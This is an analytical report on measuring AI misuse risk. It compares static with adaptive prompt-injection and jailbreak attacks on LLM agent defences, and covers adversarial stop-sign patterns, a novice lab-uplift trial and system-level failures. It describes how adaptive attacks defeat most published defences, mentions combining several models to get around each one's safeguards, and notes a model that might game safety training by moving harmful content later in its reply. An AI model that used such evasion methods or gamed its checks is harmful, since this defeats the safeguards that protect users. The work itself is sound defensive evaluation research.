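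The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. An attacker can deliberately break this assumption, for example by rewriting a query after seeing it refused. Jones and colleagues say they studied only attackers who don't adapt. Their forecast can therefore estimate what happens when many people try similar things, but not when one person keeps improving an attack.

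The forecast can also fail without an adaptive attacker. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested it on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the worst case for all eleven models. They show mathematically that this can happen when a rare kind of prompt is absent from the small test. If one prompt in a hundred million is especially dangerous, a test of a million will probably contain none, while ten billion real prompts will contain about a hundred. The pattern among the ordinary prompts may not reveal them.

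Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model to make the forecast accurate. Training that altered the model very little cut the squared forecast error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2. They warn that a model might learn to score well without becoming safer, for example by moving a bad answer later in its reply. They recommend checking the model with measurements that the training didn't use.

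*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a deliberately unsafe version of a model to estimate how often the original would give a harmful answer. The unsafe version produces harmful answers often enough to study, and the method weights each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. An answer with a probability of one in ten from the unsafe model and one in a million from the original would get a weight of 0.00001. This turns a test with weakened safeguards into an estimate for the model that people use. But each estimate covers only one query, so the tester still has to know which queries attackers will send.

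### The objection that the tests are artificial

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that AI developers who test their models by attacking them concentrate on flaws in individual models and neglect the interactions between models, users and surroundings. They add that real attacks are often less sophisticated than those in academic papers. On this view, the email experiment is of little use because it tested an assistant without its filter and used emails that nobody would send.

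An existence proof needs to be only as realistic as the claim it supports. If a company says that its assistant never obeys commands in emails, one genuinely successful attack disproves this, however contrived the email. Chouldechova and colleagues also allow for existence proofs, because such attacks can reveal unexpected problems even though they don't measure how common those problems are. If the company instead says that its filter stops all such emails, a test without the filter can't disprove that, and the tester would have to get one email through the working product.

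The objection is therefore valid against treating three successes in ten as a 30% risk to users, but not against the claim that the failure is possible. The point about unsophisticated attacks may even favour simple experiments, because a plain command in an email could resemble a real attack more closely than an elaborate one from a research paper.

Simplification can still mislead a tester about why the failure matters. In a short email with nothing else in it, the planted command may stand out more than it would in a long thread, and the assistant may obey it for that reason. The company would then learn little from the result about what would happen in its customers' inboxes. The tester can check this by putting the same command into longer, more ordinary emails, which takes much less work than simulating a whole company.

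## Attackers who adapt to the defence

The tester in the calendar experiment wrote one sentence and sent it in ten emails. This was a static attack, meaning it was fixed in advance. A real attacker whose first seven emails failed would probably reword the sentence and try again. An attack is adaptive if the attacker designs it with knowledge of the defence, or revises it after seeing how the defence responds.

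Writers use "adaptive" for two separate advantages. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training AI agents to resist attack, calls an attacker who knows how the defence works "defense-adaptive" and one who keeps trying and revising "iterative-adaptive". According to the paper, machine-learning papers tend to use "adaptive" in the first sense and security researchers in the second. An attacker can have one advantage without the other. A burglar might have read the alarm's manual but get only one try, or might never have seen the manual but be able to come back every night.

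Most of the evidence is about prompt injection, in which text from an outsider, such as the sentence in the emails, diverts an agent from its user's task. Some is about jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker.

### An average and a maximum

Let s(a, d) be the chance that attack a succeeds against defence d. A static test uses a list of n attacks that the tester chose beforehand, and estimates their average success:

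(1/n) × [s(a₁, d) + s(a₂, d) + … + s(aₙ, d)]

An adaptive attacker looks for the best attack available:

max s(a, d), over every attack a in A(d)

Here A(d) is the set of attacks that the attacker can find, within some budget, after seeing the defence. If this set includes the tester's list, its maximum success rate can't be lower than the list's average, and may be far higher. Suppose 99 of the 100 attacks on a list never work and one always does. The static test gives 1%, but an attacker who finds the one that works will succeed every time. Even a score of 0% doesn't show that the maximum is low, because the best attack may not be on the list. Attackers who can choose among several routes through a system have a similar advantage.

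A published adaptive rate is usually the average, across tasks, of the best result the attacker found on each. The tester sets a number of tasks, lets the attacker search for a working attack on each, and reports the share of tasks on which the search succeeded.

A longer list of attacks doesn't necessarily bring the average closer to the maximum. A study by He and colleagues compared two automated methods of collecting attacks on a small language model, Qwen3-4B. One method found 7,132 successful attacks and the other 4,282. When the model was trained with reinforcement learning on the larger collection, the strongest of three new attacks still succeeded in 47.5% of cases, compared with 27.5% after the same training on the smaller one. The researchers think the larger collection mostly repeated a few ideas in different words.

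### Twenty tests of published defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tried to break 12 published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. They chose an attack method to suit each defence and ran it with plenty of computation. They also held a contest in which more than 500 people attacked some of the same defences for prizes. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time.

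| Kind of defence | Result with fixed attacks | Result with adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model (Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO) | As low as 1% for the first two | Above 95% for all three |
| Training on known attacks (Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign) | 2% for MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filters (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor) | 0% for PIGuard on Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71% for PIGuard, above 90% for the others |
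| Checks that rely on a secret (Data Sentinel, MELON) | Almost no missed attacks reported for Data Sentinel | Data Sentinel bypassed in every case, 95% for MELON |

The tests differed between defences, so the table can't rank all twelve. For the defences that they tested on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks, Nasr and colleagues also ran the same attacks on models with no added defence. Some of the results for two models were:

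| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack succeeded 0% of the time against GPT-5 Mini with or without a defence, so that test couldn't show whether any defence helped. Results from the adaptive attack suggest that some did. PIGuard reduced the attack's success rate on both models, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

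Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) had found much the same in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, which tested eight defences on two small agents. They used 100 test cases and gave the attacker full access to the agents and the defences. Attacks adapted to the defences succeeded more than half the time against each of the eight. One detector had flagged 61% of the original attacks but caught only 1% of the adapted attacks on one agent and 10% on the other.

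The original static attacks had succeeded 56% of the time against the first agent and 9% against the second when neither had a defence. The second agent therefore did much worse against adaptive attacks with a defence than it had against static attacks without one. This was because the 9% was a poor measure of its original weakness, not because the defences had made it weaker.

### What knowledge and practice each add

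Nasr and colleagues' work on the MELON defence suggests roughly how much attackers gain from knowing a defence. On one model, their automated search succeeded 76% of the time with no information about MELON and 95% of the time with full information from the paper and code. The search could revise its attacks in both cases, so the information added 19 percentage points to what it achieved through revision alone.

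In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) tested attacking models on three simulated tasks. An attacking model that had 15 attempts and could see its earlier attempts and the replies succeeded in 13 of 36 trials. One that had 15 attempts but no memory of them succeeded in none of 36, so repetition alone can't explain the difference.

The main experiment used 21 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attacked the other two and itself. The attacker could learn from round to round, while the defending model started afresh each time.

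| Rounds allowed | Opus 4.6 defending | GPT-5.4 defending | Gemini 2.5 Pro defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

A test that stopped after one round would have found almost nothing. The overall rate was still rising when the experiment ended, so the figure in the last row is not an upper limit.

These percentages come from only five trials per pair of models on each task, and even no successes in five trials is compatible with a true success rate of 43%. The overall gap between Opus and GPT-5.4 could easily be due to chance. Jain and colleagues retested some of the larger differences with more trials. On a task that involved protecting another user's password, attackers beat Opus in 30 of 60 trials and Gemini in 3 of 60. On a task involving forged authority, they beat Gemini in 26 of 60 and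 Opus in none, so which of the two models was safer depended on the task.

### A defence that held

Progent is a defence that works outside the language model. It checks each action an agent tries to take against a set of rules and blocks any that the rules don't allow. An attacker who persuades the agent to try something harmful therefore still has to get the action past the rules.

In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), Narisetty, Kore and colleagues tested Progent on a small open-weight agent in three simulated applications. A standard attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. They then wrote an attack aimed at the only part of Progent that relies on a language model, the part that writes and updates the rules. This attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. Progent's developers had reported success rates between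 about 0.5% and 4.2% for their own adaptive attacks.

This outcome is very different from those of the twelve defences, plausibly because a fixed rule applies however the attacker words the attack. The attacker therefore has to subvert whatever writes the rules or do the harm through permitted actions. But the evidence is thin, because Narisetty and colleagues tried only one hand-written attack on one weak model, and their work had not been peer reviewed. They work for LaunchSafe, which builds security products on the same principle. In one of the three applications, no attack succeeded even without Progent, so the result depends on the other two. Progent also cut the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45% to 27%.

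### A strong defence or a weak attack

A failed adaptive attack can mean that no good attack exists within the attacker's budget, or that one exists but the attacker didn't find it. In the notation above, the tester has measured s(a, d) only for the attacks tried, and the maximum could be higher.

The Progent figures suggest that the special attack was weak. An attacker who knows about Progent can still use the standard attack, so the best available attack must succeed at least 4.2% of the time overall. The special attack did better than the standard one in the banking application (3.7% against 1.9%) but worse in the messaging application (4.2% against 10.8%). An attacker who picked the better of the two for each application would have averaged about 4.8%, which is still low but higher than either published average.

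Narisetty and colleagues suspect that their attack was less persuasive to the agent, which may have outweighed the advantage it gained against the rules. They could check this by running the same attack on the agent without Progent. If it succeeded far less than 25.8% of the time, the attack was weak even without the defence. They could also count how often the agent attempted the harmful action and how often Progent blocked it. Many blocked attempts would be good evidence for Progent, but few attempts would be little evidence either way.

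It also helps to test with more than one attacker. In an experiment by Jain et al., Opus succeeded in 17% of its attacks, Gemini in 12% and GPT-5.4 in 5%, against the same three defending models. A tester who had used only GPT-5.4 would have thought all three defenders much safer. Part of the difference may come from attacking models refusing to attack. Success also varied between two automated searches that He et al. ran on gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI open-weight model. With about 250 attempts per task each, one search succeeded on 50% of tasks and the other on 92.5%.

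After the same model was trained with He and colleagues' method, the two attack searches succeeded on 5% and 10% of the tasks. This is better evidence for the defence than a single failed attack, because both searches had worked well on the model before this training. The evidence is still limited. The searches could learn from the model's behaviour, but nobody had adjusted them to exploit the training method, and there were only 40 tasks, so the two rates represent two and four successes.

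If success is still rising when the budget runs out, the tester has probably not reached the maximum. A plateau is more reassuring, although the search may have got stuck. Nasr and colleagues' search usually levelled off after 100 to 200 attempts, but they expected restarting it several times to do better because results varied a lot between runs.

The best reason to trust a defence is an argument for why attacks can't work, which testers can try to refute. Some defences make the agent settle its whole plan before it reads any outside text, so the text can't add new steps. Nasr and colleagues left these defences out of their experiments because their attacks were bound to fail on most of the chosen tasks. Such a defence suits fewer tasks, since an agent often has to read something before it knows what to do. It also leaves other attacks possible. Narisetty and colleagues point out that the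 designers of CaMeL, one such system, showed that it could still leak information.

### Whether removing the safeguards avoids the problem

An unmitigated test runs the model without safeguards. If the model still can't cause the harm, the case for ruling out that risk doesn't depend on how well the safeguards would resist an attacker who adapts to them.

If the model can do the harm, as the Astra models could on AISI's Zero Energy range, the case for the product has to rest on its safeguards, which the unmitigated test does not measure. Two companies selling the same model would have the same unmitigated score even if a determined attacker got past one company's filter in 13 attempts and failed to get past the other's in a year.

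Switching off the safeguards also doesn't guarantee a worst-case test. The attack success rate against GPT-5 Mini with no added defence rose from 0% with a fixed attack to 75% with an adaptive one, and the second of Zhan and colleagues' agents had a similar hidden weakness. A tester who removed every safeguard but used only a fixed attack would have concluded that both were fairly resistant. Weak elicitation is the equivalent mistake in a test of what a model can do when asked.

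### The advantages of laboratory attackers

The objection that these attackers have more queries, better access and more time than real ones is partly right. Zhan and colleagues' attacker could inspect the inner workings of both the agent and the defence. Nasr and colleagues gave their search a filter's rating of how suspicious each attempt was. They say they were not studying how hard each defence is to break. In their view, a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in a day doesn't offer real security.

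That is a reasonable standard for calling a defence robust, but it is less useful for estimating harm. Many would-be attackers don't have such a cluster, and a company may close an account after a few dozen suspicious requests. Someone who plants a command in an email usually can't watch what the assistant does with it.

Attackers achieved several of the results without all these advantages, though. Where Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded on AgentDojo, it typically took between 13 and 110 attempts, depending on the model and defence. The contestants didn't know which defence they faced, or whether there was one. Between them they succeeded in all 29 of the situations that the automated search also attacked, while the search succeeded in 69%. Among contestants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75%, so the group's 100% overstates what most individuals would achieve.

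The contest also shows how an average can hide this. On one task, only 0.2% of submissions succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with Prompt Sandwiching. Many submissions came from beginners, and Nasr and colleagues warn that the average contestant is a misleading measure. One success was enough to break the defence, and whoever finds a working attack can share it with people who couldn't have found it themselves.

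Contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it worked, which is probably the laboratory advantage a real attacker would miss most. An attacker may be able to regain it by buying the same product and practising in private. Jain and colleagues replayed sequences of successful attacks unchanged, and they worked again in 67% of trials against the model on which the attacker had developed them, compared with 12% against the other models. Keeping secret which model a product uses may therefore help, but not reliably, since attacks developed on GPT-5.4 worked against Gemini in 26 of 36 trials.

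The best answer to the objection is to report success rates at several attack budgets. Narisetty and colleagues quote such figures, which Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks. An adaptive attack succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, at least one in a hundred would have succeeded over 99% of the time, so some tasks were evidently much harder to attack than others. A company that can reliably stop an attacker after one attempt can use the one-attempt figure, but a company whose attackers can keep opening new accounts should use the hundred-attempt figure or a higher one.

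A static test can't provide these figures, even for an attacker who can make only a few attempts. An amateur with ten tries will still reword the prompt after the first one fails.

### What a reader needs to know about the attacker

An attack success rate means little unless the reader also knows what the attacker knew, what budget they had and what rule determined when they stopped. The four studies that tested recent agents with automated or hand-written attacks differ on all three.

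| Study | What the attacker knew or saw | Budget for each task | When the attack stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues, automated search on AgentDojo | The agent's responses, and in some tests details of the defence | Up to 800 attempts | Search for a first success, or the end of the budget |
| Jain and colleagues | Its earlier attempts, the replies and the scorer's feedback | 15 rounds | First success |
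| He and colleagues | The agent's behaviour, with no instructions specific to the defence | 248 or 250 attempts | First success |
| Narisetty and colleagues | How Progent works, but no feedback from earlier attempts | One attempt in each of three runs | After that attempt |

The attacker in He and colleagues' tests could practise but had no tailored plan, and its success rate was 10% or less. Narisetty and colleagues gave their attacker a tailored plan but no chance to practise, and it succeeded 2.6% of the time. Both attackers are described as "adaptive", but these low rates came from different kinds of test. Neither defence faced an attacker with both advantages in these experiments.

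The rule for when an attacker stops affects what a reported success rate means. Suppose an attacker has up to 20 attempts at each of ten tasks and moves on after a success. The attacker succeeds on the tenth attempt at five tasks and fails all 20 attempts at each of the other five. That is five successes in 150 attempts, so the success rate is 3.3% per attempt and 50% per task. A developer could truthfully publish either figure, but the per-task rate is what matters if a single success is enough to cause harm.

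Testers also have to decide when to stop improving the attack, and a company testing its own defence has a reason to stop early. Nasr and colleagues argue that no experiment of this kind can prove a defence robust, and that the tester's job is to try as hard as possible to break it and fail. Testers should therefore report how many different attacks they tried, how long they spent on them, and whether anyone who would have gained from breaking the defence had a chance to try.

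## When a component failure becomes a system failure

In many tests, an attack counts as a success as soon as one part of a product, such as a language model or a filter, does the wrong thing. One such mistake is often not enough to cause harm, because other parts may correct it or make it irrelevant. Research on self-driving cars offers an unusually clear example, since the same attack can be measured first on an object detector and then on a simulated car that relies on it.

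### A hidden stop sign

An object detector is a program that looks for signs, pedestrians and other things in each camera frame. Researchers have designed printed patterns that can be stuck on a stop sign to make a detector miss it. They usually reported how many frames the detector got wrong. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, investigated whether the car would also fail to stop.

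The researchers tested four detectors against the most effective published patterns for fooling them. They printed the altered signs at full size, set them up beside a real road and filmed them at distances from 45 metres down to 4 metres. The attacks' average success rate over these distances was 71.2% against YOLO v2, about 53% for each of two patterns against YOLO v3, 41.0% against YOLO v5 and 5.2% against Faster R-CNN.

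Wang and colleagues then used these miss rates in a simulated car. A tracker combined the detector's results from successive frames, a planner decided what to do, and a controller worked the brakes. The car made ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph, which are common speeds on roads with stop signs. Wherever it stopped reliably for an ordinary sign, it also stopped for every altered one, with no stop-line violations.

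The distance at which the detector missed the sign explains most of this. A car travelling at speed v that can slow down at a rate a needs a distance of

v² / (2a)

to stop. With hard braking of 6 metres per second squared, that is about 10 metres at 25 mph, 15 at 30 mph and 20 at 35 mph. The patterns worked best from far away, where the sign is small in the picture and the car doesn't yet need to see it. One pattern against YOLO v3 still left the sign visible in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, so at 30 mph the car was already tracking the sign when it had to brake.

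The averages also made some of the patterns look more effective than they were. YOLO v2 has a short range and missed even an ordinary stop sign in every frame from beyond 20 metres. Scored the same way, an ordinary sign would have had a "success rate" of about 66%, compared with 71.2% for the altered one.

### Patterns designed around the whole car

Wang and colleagues next redesigned the patterns to work at the distances that matter for braking. The table shows how often YOLO v5 missed each kind of sign.

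| Distance from the sign | Ordinary sign | Original pattern | Redesigned pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 15 metres | 0% | 0% | 4.3% |
| 15 to 20 metres | 0% | 0.3% | 47.2% |
| 20 to 25 metres | 1.3% | 11.8% | 93.4% |
| 25 to 30 metres | 10.6% | 51.6% | 99.7% |
| 30 to 35 metres | 47.7% | 96.1% | 100% |

At 35 mph, the car has to start braking about 20 metres from the line. Just before that point, the original pattern hid the sign in 12% of frames and the redesigned one in 93%. The car crossed the line in none of its ten runs with the original pattern and in all ten with the redesigned one. At 30 mph, it crossed in 80% of runs. At 25 mph, where it can start braking as late as about 10 metres from the line, it crossed in only 10% of runs, and even that required a further adjustment to the pattern.

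Across the six combinations of detector and speed in this comparison, the violation rate rose from zero to an average of about 70%. This increase was hard to predict from the component scores. Against YOLO v2, a partly redesigned pattern scored 74.2%, only three points more than the original, but it made the car cross the line in 90% of runs at 25 mph.

Even the original patterns sometimes caused violations. When the simulated car braked more gently, at 3.4 metres per second squared, it needed about 36 metres to stop from 35 mph, so it had to detect the sign from further away. The original pattern against YOLO v5 then caused violations in 20% of runs with one common tracker setting and 50% with another. In a separate test, a patterned T-shirt from earlier research hid a pedestrian from the detectors. It caused collisions in 47% of runs on average before it was redesigned and 82% afterwards.

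A reader who saw only the 71.2% would have wrongly expected many cars to run the stop sign. It would also have been wrong to conclude from the zero that the car was safe from such patterns, because those tested had been designed to fool the detector. The result no longer held once someone designed patterns to make the car itself fail. Adaptive attackers cause the same problem for safeguards.

The redesigned attacks also have limits. The attacker had full access to the detector, and the car was simulated, although the miss rates came from real signs on a real road. The simulated car relied only on its camera, whereas some cars could check the camera against laser sensors.

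### How many frames have to fail

It's tempting to explain the car's resistance by the number of chances it gets. Suppose a pattern makes the detector miss the sign in 60% of frames, and the car sees 20 frames before it has to brake. If the frames are independent, the chance of missing the sign in all of them is

0.6²⁰ ≈ 0.00004

or about 0.004%. An attack that succeeds more often than not on a single frame would then almost never hide the sign completely.

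Real frames are unlikely to be independent, because successive pictures share the same light, angle and background. Suppose the miss rate is 95% on the half of approaches with glare and 25% on the other half. The average is still 60%, but the chance of missing all 20 frames is now about 18%. If the detector misses either all the frames in an approach or none of them, the chance rises to 60%.

The calculation also assumes that one detection is enough. Trackers usually require more, so that the car doesn't brake for a single false alarm. The settings that Wang and colleagues took from Apollo, Baidu's driving software, start tracking an object after four detections in a row and drop it after six misses in a row. With independent frames and a 60% miss rate, the detector would fail to get four in a row about 75% of the time. The same miss rate therefore gives a system failure rate of 0.004% or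 75%, depending on whether the tracker, a separate component, requires one detection or four in a row.

Correlation between frames can lower the car's failure rate under the four-in-a-row rule. A detector that detects either everything or nothing would fail 60% of the time, compared with 75% if the frames were independent. Correlation raises the failure rate when the miss rate is low. At a miss rate of 10%, the detector would fail to get four detections in a row less than 0.1% of the time if the frames were independent, but 10% of the time if they all failed together.

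The simulator in the stop-sign tests dropped detections at random within each range of distances, as though a miss in one frame had no bearing on the next. Where the original patterns hid the sign only occasionally, that assumption made the car look safer than it would be if misses came in clusters.

### Commercial cars that remember a sign

A later study, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), used real cars instead of a simulated one. It tested four 2023 or 2024 models from leading brands in the American market, each with a feature that reads road signs and displays them to the driver. The researchers had no access to the cars' software, so they used three published methods to develop patterns on two public detectors, then tried the patterns on the cars.

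They tested stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs on the roof of a parking structure. Some cars could not read both types, so there were 30 combinations of car, sign, method and detector, and they ran each one three times. The car displayed the sign correctly every time in 28 combinations and failed every time in the other two, which both involved the same car and a stop sign. The methods' overall success rate was therefore 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced them, when a pattern was carried over from one model to another.

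The 6.7% is not a safe upper limit. Zero successes in three runs is compatible with a true success rate of up to 71%. The cars also drove at 5 mph, the speed limit on the roof. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres at that speed, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 mph, so the cars had far more time than usual to detect the sign. On the other hand, a missing dashboard symbol does not necessarily cause an accident, because a driver who is looking at the road can still see the stop sign. No one measured how often drivers would see it.

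Three of the four cars also kept signs in memory after they were hidden. The researchers showed a parked car a sign for one second, hid the sign, waited a minute and then drove the car past the spot. These three cars still behaved as though the sign was there until they had passed its position. An ordinary tracker typically keeps an object in memory for less than three seconds.

Memory changes what an attacker has to achieve. Divide the approach into m stretches, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and let f₁ to fₘ be the attack's success rates on them. To hide a real sign, the attack has to succeed on every stretch:

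f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

To make the car see a sign that isn't there, it has to succeed on only one:

1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ)

If the attack succeeds half the time on each of five stretches, it hides a real sign 3% of the time and creates a false one 97% of the time. A conventional average would give 50% for both.

Wang and colleagues rescored earlier attacks in this way, using attackers with full access to the detector. The average success rates for three hiding attacks fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, from 87.1% to 45.1%, and from 47.5% to 5.2%. One research group had published both a hiding attack and an attack that creates false signs. By the usual measure, the hiding attack was about three times as successful as the false-sign attack. Allowing for memory, the false-sign attack succeeded more often, at 87.6% compared with 45.1%.

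These formulas multiply the success rates as if the stretches were independent, so they have the same weakness as the calculation with 20 frames. Memory also can't fully explain why the real cars did so well, because the car without memory resisted every altered stop sign and the car that twice failed to show a stop sign had one. Wang and colleagues suggest only that memory may be a major factor.

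A chat service that closes an account after one flagged message has a similar kind of memory. Someone seeking harmful help from that account has to get past the filter with every message, an effect that a test of the filter alone would not measure.

### Novices in a laboratory

When the danger is that a language model might help someone make a biological weapon, the user is part of the system. A model may be able to answer a laboratory question correctly, but the user has to ask the question, recognise a good answer and carry out the procedure by hand.

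*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a randomised trial run by Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. The trial recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It assigned 77 to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models.

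The participants then worked for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together resembled the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions or teachers, and had to find out for themselves which materials they needed. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

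The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without them (6.6%) did so, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

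The models seemed to help more with parts of the work. In the cell task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, but the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Participants with models also got further on average, and a higher share of them completed each of 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplied success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the statistical model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range. The estimate suggests a modest benefit, but the interval also includes no benefit. This analysis carries less weight than the main result because the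 researchers had not planned it in advance.

### What the participants did with the models

Participants could use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available during the last weeks. The models ran without their safety classifiers, so blocking by classifiers can't explain the disappointing results, although trained refusals may still have blocked some useful answers.

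A second experiment used several of the same models and got a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

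The two experiments measured different things, so the figures 4.16 and 1.42 aren't directly comparable. But the models were of the same generation, so a lack of general ability probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Laboratory work involves steps that a written answer leaves out. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

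Users can also fail to make full use of a model. Zhang and colleagues found that the models often did better alone than the novices using them. In the laboratory, 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image to one, and those who used the models most did no better at growing cells. A model's benchmark score can therefore overstate what a novice will achieve with it, even on written tasks.

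The models' own mistakes mattered too. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), a study for SecureBio, which develops biosecurity tests for AI, and the research institute RAND. In the DNA task, participants had to choose the right pieces from a collection and then assemble them. The original analysis counted 56 of the participants with models as having requested the correct pieces, but only 12 completed the task, so most seemed to have failed at the lab work.

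However, many of the 56 had requested wrong pieces along with the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. According to the notebooks, only 29 people made their last attempt with pieces and a method that could have worked. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the 21% from the original count of 56. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that bad advice from the models may explain part of the poor result. But 41% may be too high for novices in general, because those who chose correctly may also have been more careful or skilful at the bench.

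The DNA task also limited how much help with the other tasks could matter. Only 12 of the 77 people with access to models completed it, so at most 12 could have completed all three central tasks, even if everyone had mastered cell growing.

### Newer models

Benchmark scores have led researchers to worry that newer models could give novices real help in the laboratory. The trial was too small to refute this. Its researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but the actual rates were lower. At those rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. METR (2026), an AI evaluation organisation one of whose researchers helped lead the trial, calls the result a snapshot of mid-2025.

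The models have also changed since the 2025 trial. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and cope better with badly written questions. They expect that a new trial could find a larger benefit. That prediction is reasonable, but it is based on improvements in the model, which is one component of the system. Nobody in the 2025 trial had these newer models in the lab, and better advice on choosing DNA might just bring more people to a later step where they fail.

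The trial doesn't confirm the worry either. Its best estimate is a modest benefit, with an interval that includes zero. Before the results came out, experts and experienced forecasters had expected a much larger benefit, predicting that 27% of participants with models would finish the central tasks, compared with 12% of those without.

Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the study also wasn't a worst-case test. Participants had some advantages over a real attacker, since they were given a laboratory and materials and didn't have to join the separate tasks into one project. But they couldn't ask a knowledgeable friend, study at home or continue after eight weeks. They were also novices, so the result provides little evidence about how much a model would help a trained biologist.

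Even a large benefit in the laboratory would not translate directly into an equal increase in harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that if a future trial found that models multiplied novices' success by five, forecasters would associate that with a doubling of the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people. No one can check this judgement against a record of such outbreaks, but an increase smaller than fivefold is plausible because some of the risk comes from accidents and from people who already have the skills.

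### Failures without a failed component

A system can also fail while all its components work as intended. This happens when the rules governing them don't suit the situation in which they have to work together.

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed in Warsaw in heavy rain. The crew expected a crosswind, so they came in fast with one wing slightly low, but by then the wind was behind them. The right main wheels touched the runway first and the left ones about nine seconds later.

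Panels on the wings called spoilers and thrust reversers on the engines help an A320 slow down after landing. Using either in flight would be very dangerous, so the aircraft's software kept them off until sensors indicated a landing. The reversers needed weight on both main landing-gear legs. The spoilers needed either that or wheels turning fast enough. One leg was still unloaded and the wheels were sliding on water, so neither condition was met and the software held back the spoilers and reversers. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment, and two of the 70 people on board died.

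The sensors had correctly detected that one leg carried too little weight, and the software had followed its rule. Polish investigators attributed the accident mainly to the crew's decisions but also cited design features that limited the use of the brakes. Separate tests of the sensors, spoilers and reversers would have found nothing wrong. Only a test that combined a fast, uneven landing with a wet runway would have revealed the problem.

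The stop-sign study contains a milder example. When Wang and colleagues compared their redesigned patterns with the originals, they included only cases in which the car always stopped for an ordinary sign. This excluded YOLO v2 at 30 and 35 mph, because the detector detected almost nothing beyond 20 metres even when no attacker had altered the sign. That range is enough for a car at 25 mph but too short for one that needs 20 metres to stop.

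Language models could fail in this way if each one is tested separately. Zhang and colleagues point out that someone could combine several models to get abilities that no single model provides, or to get around each model's safeguards. Each model might refuse exactly the requests its developer wanted it to refuse, while the user collects harmless-looking pieces from all of them. Even if a developer has ruled out serious help from its own model, a user might still get that help by combining it with others.

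## Calculating system risk from component results

To get from a detector's misses to a car's failure to stop, the researchers in the stop-sign study needed the car's speed, its braking distance and the rules of its tracker. Estimating the harm from a misused AI product also takes quantities that a test of the model doesn't supply. One way to combine them is to calculate

P(attempt) × P(safeguards fail | attempt) × P(success | safeguards fail) × harm

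for each scenario that could cause harm, and then add up the results. The vertical bar means "given".

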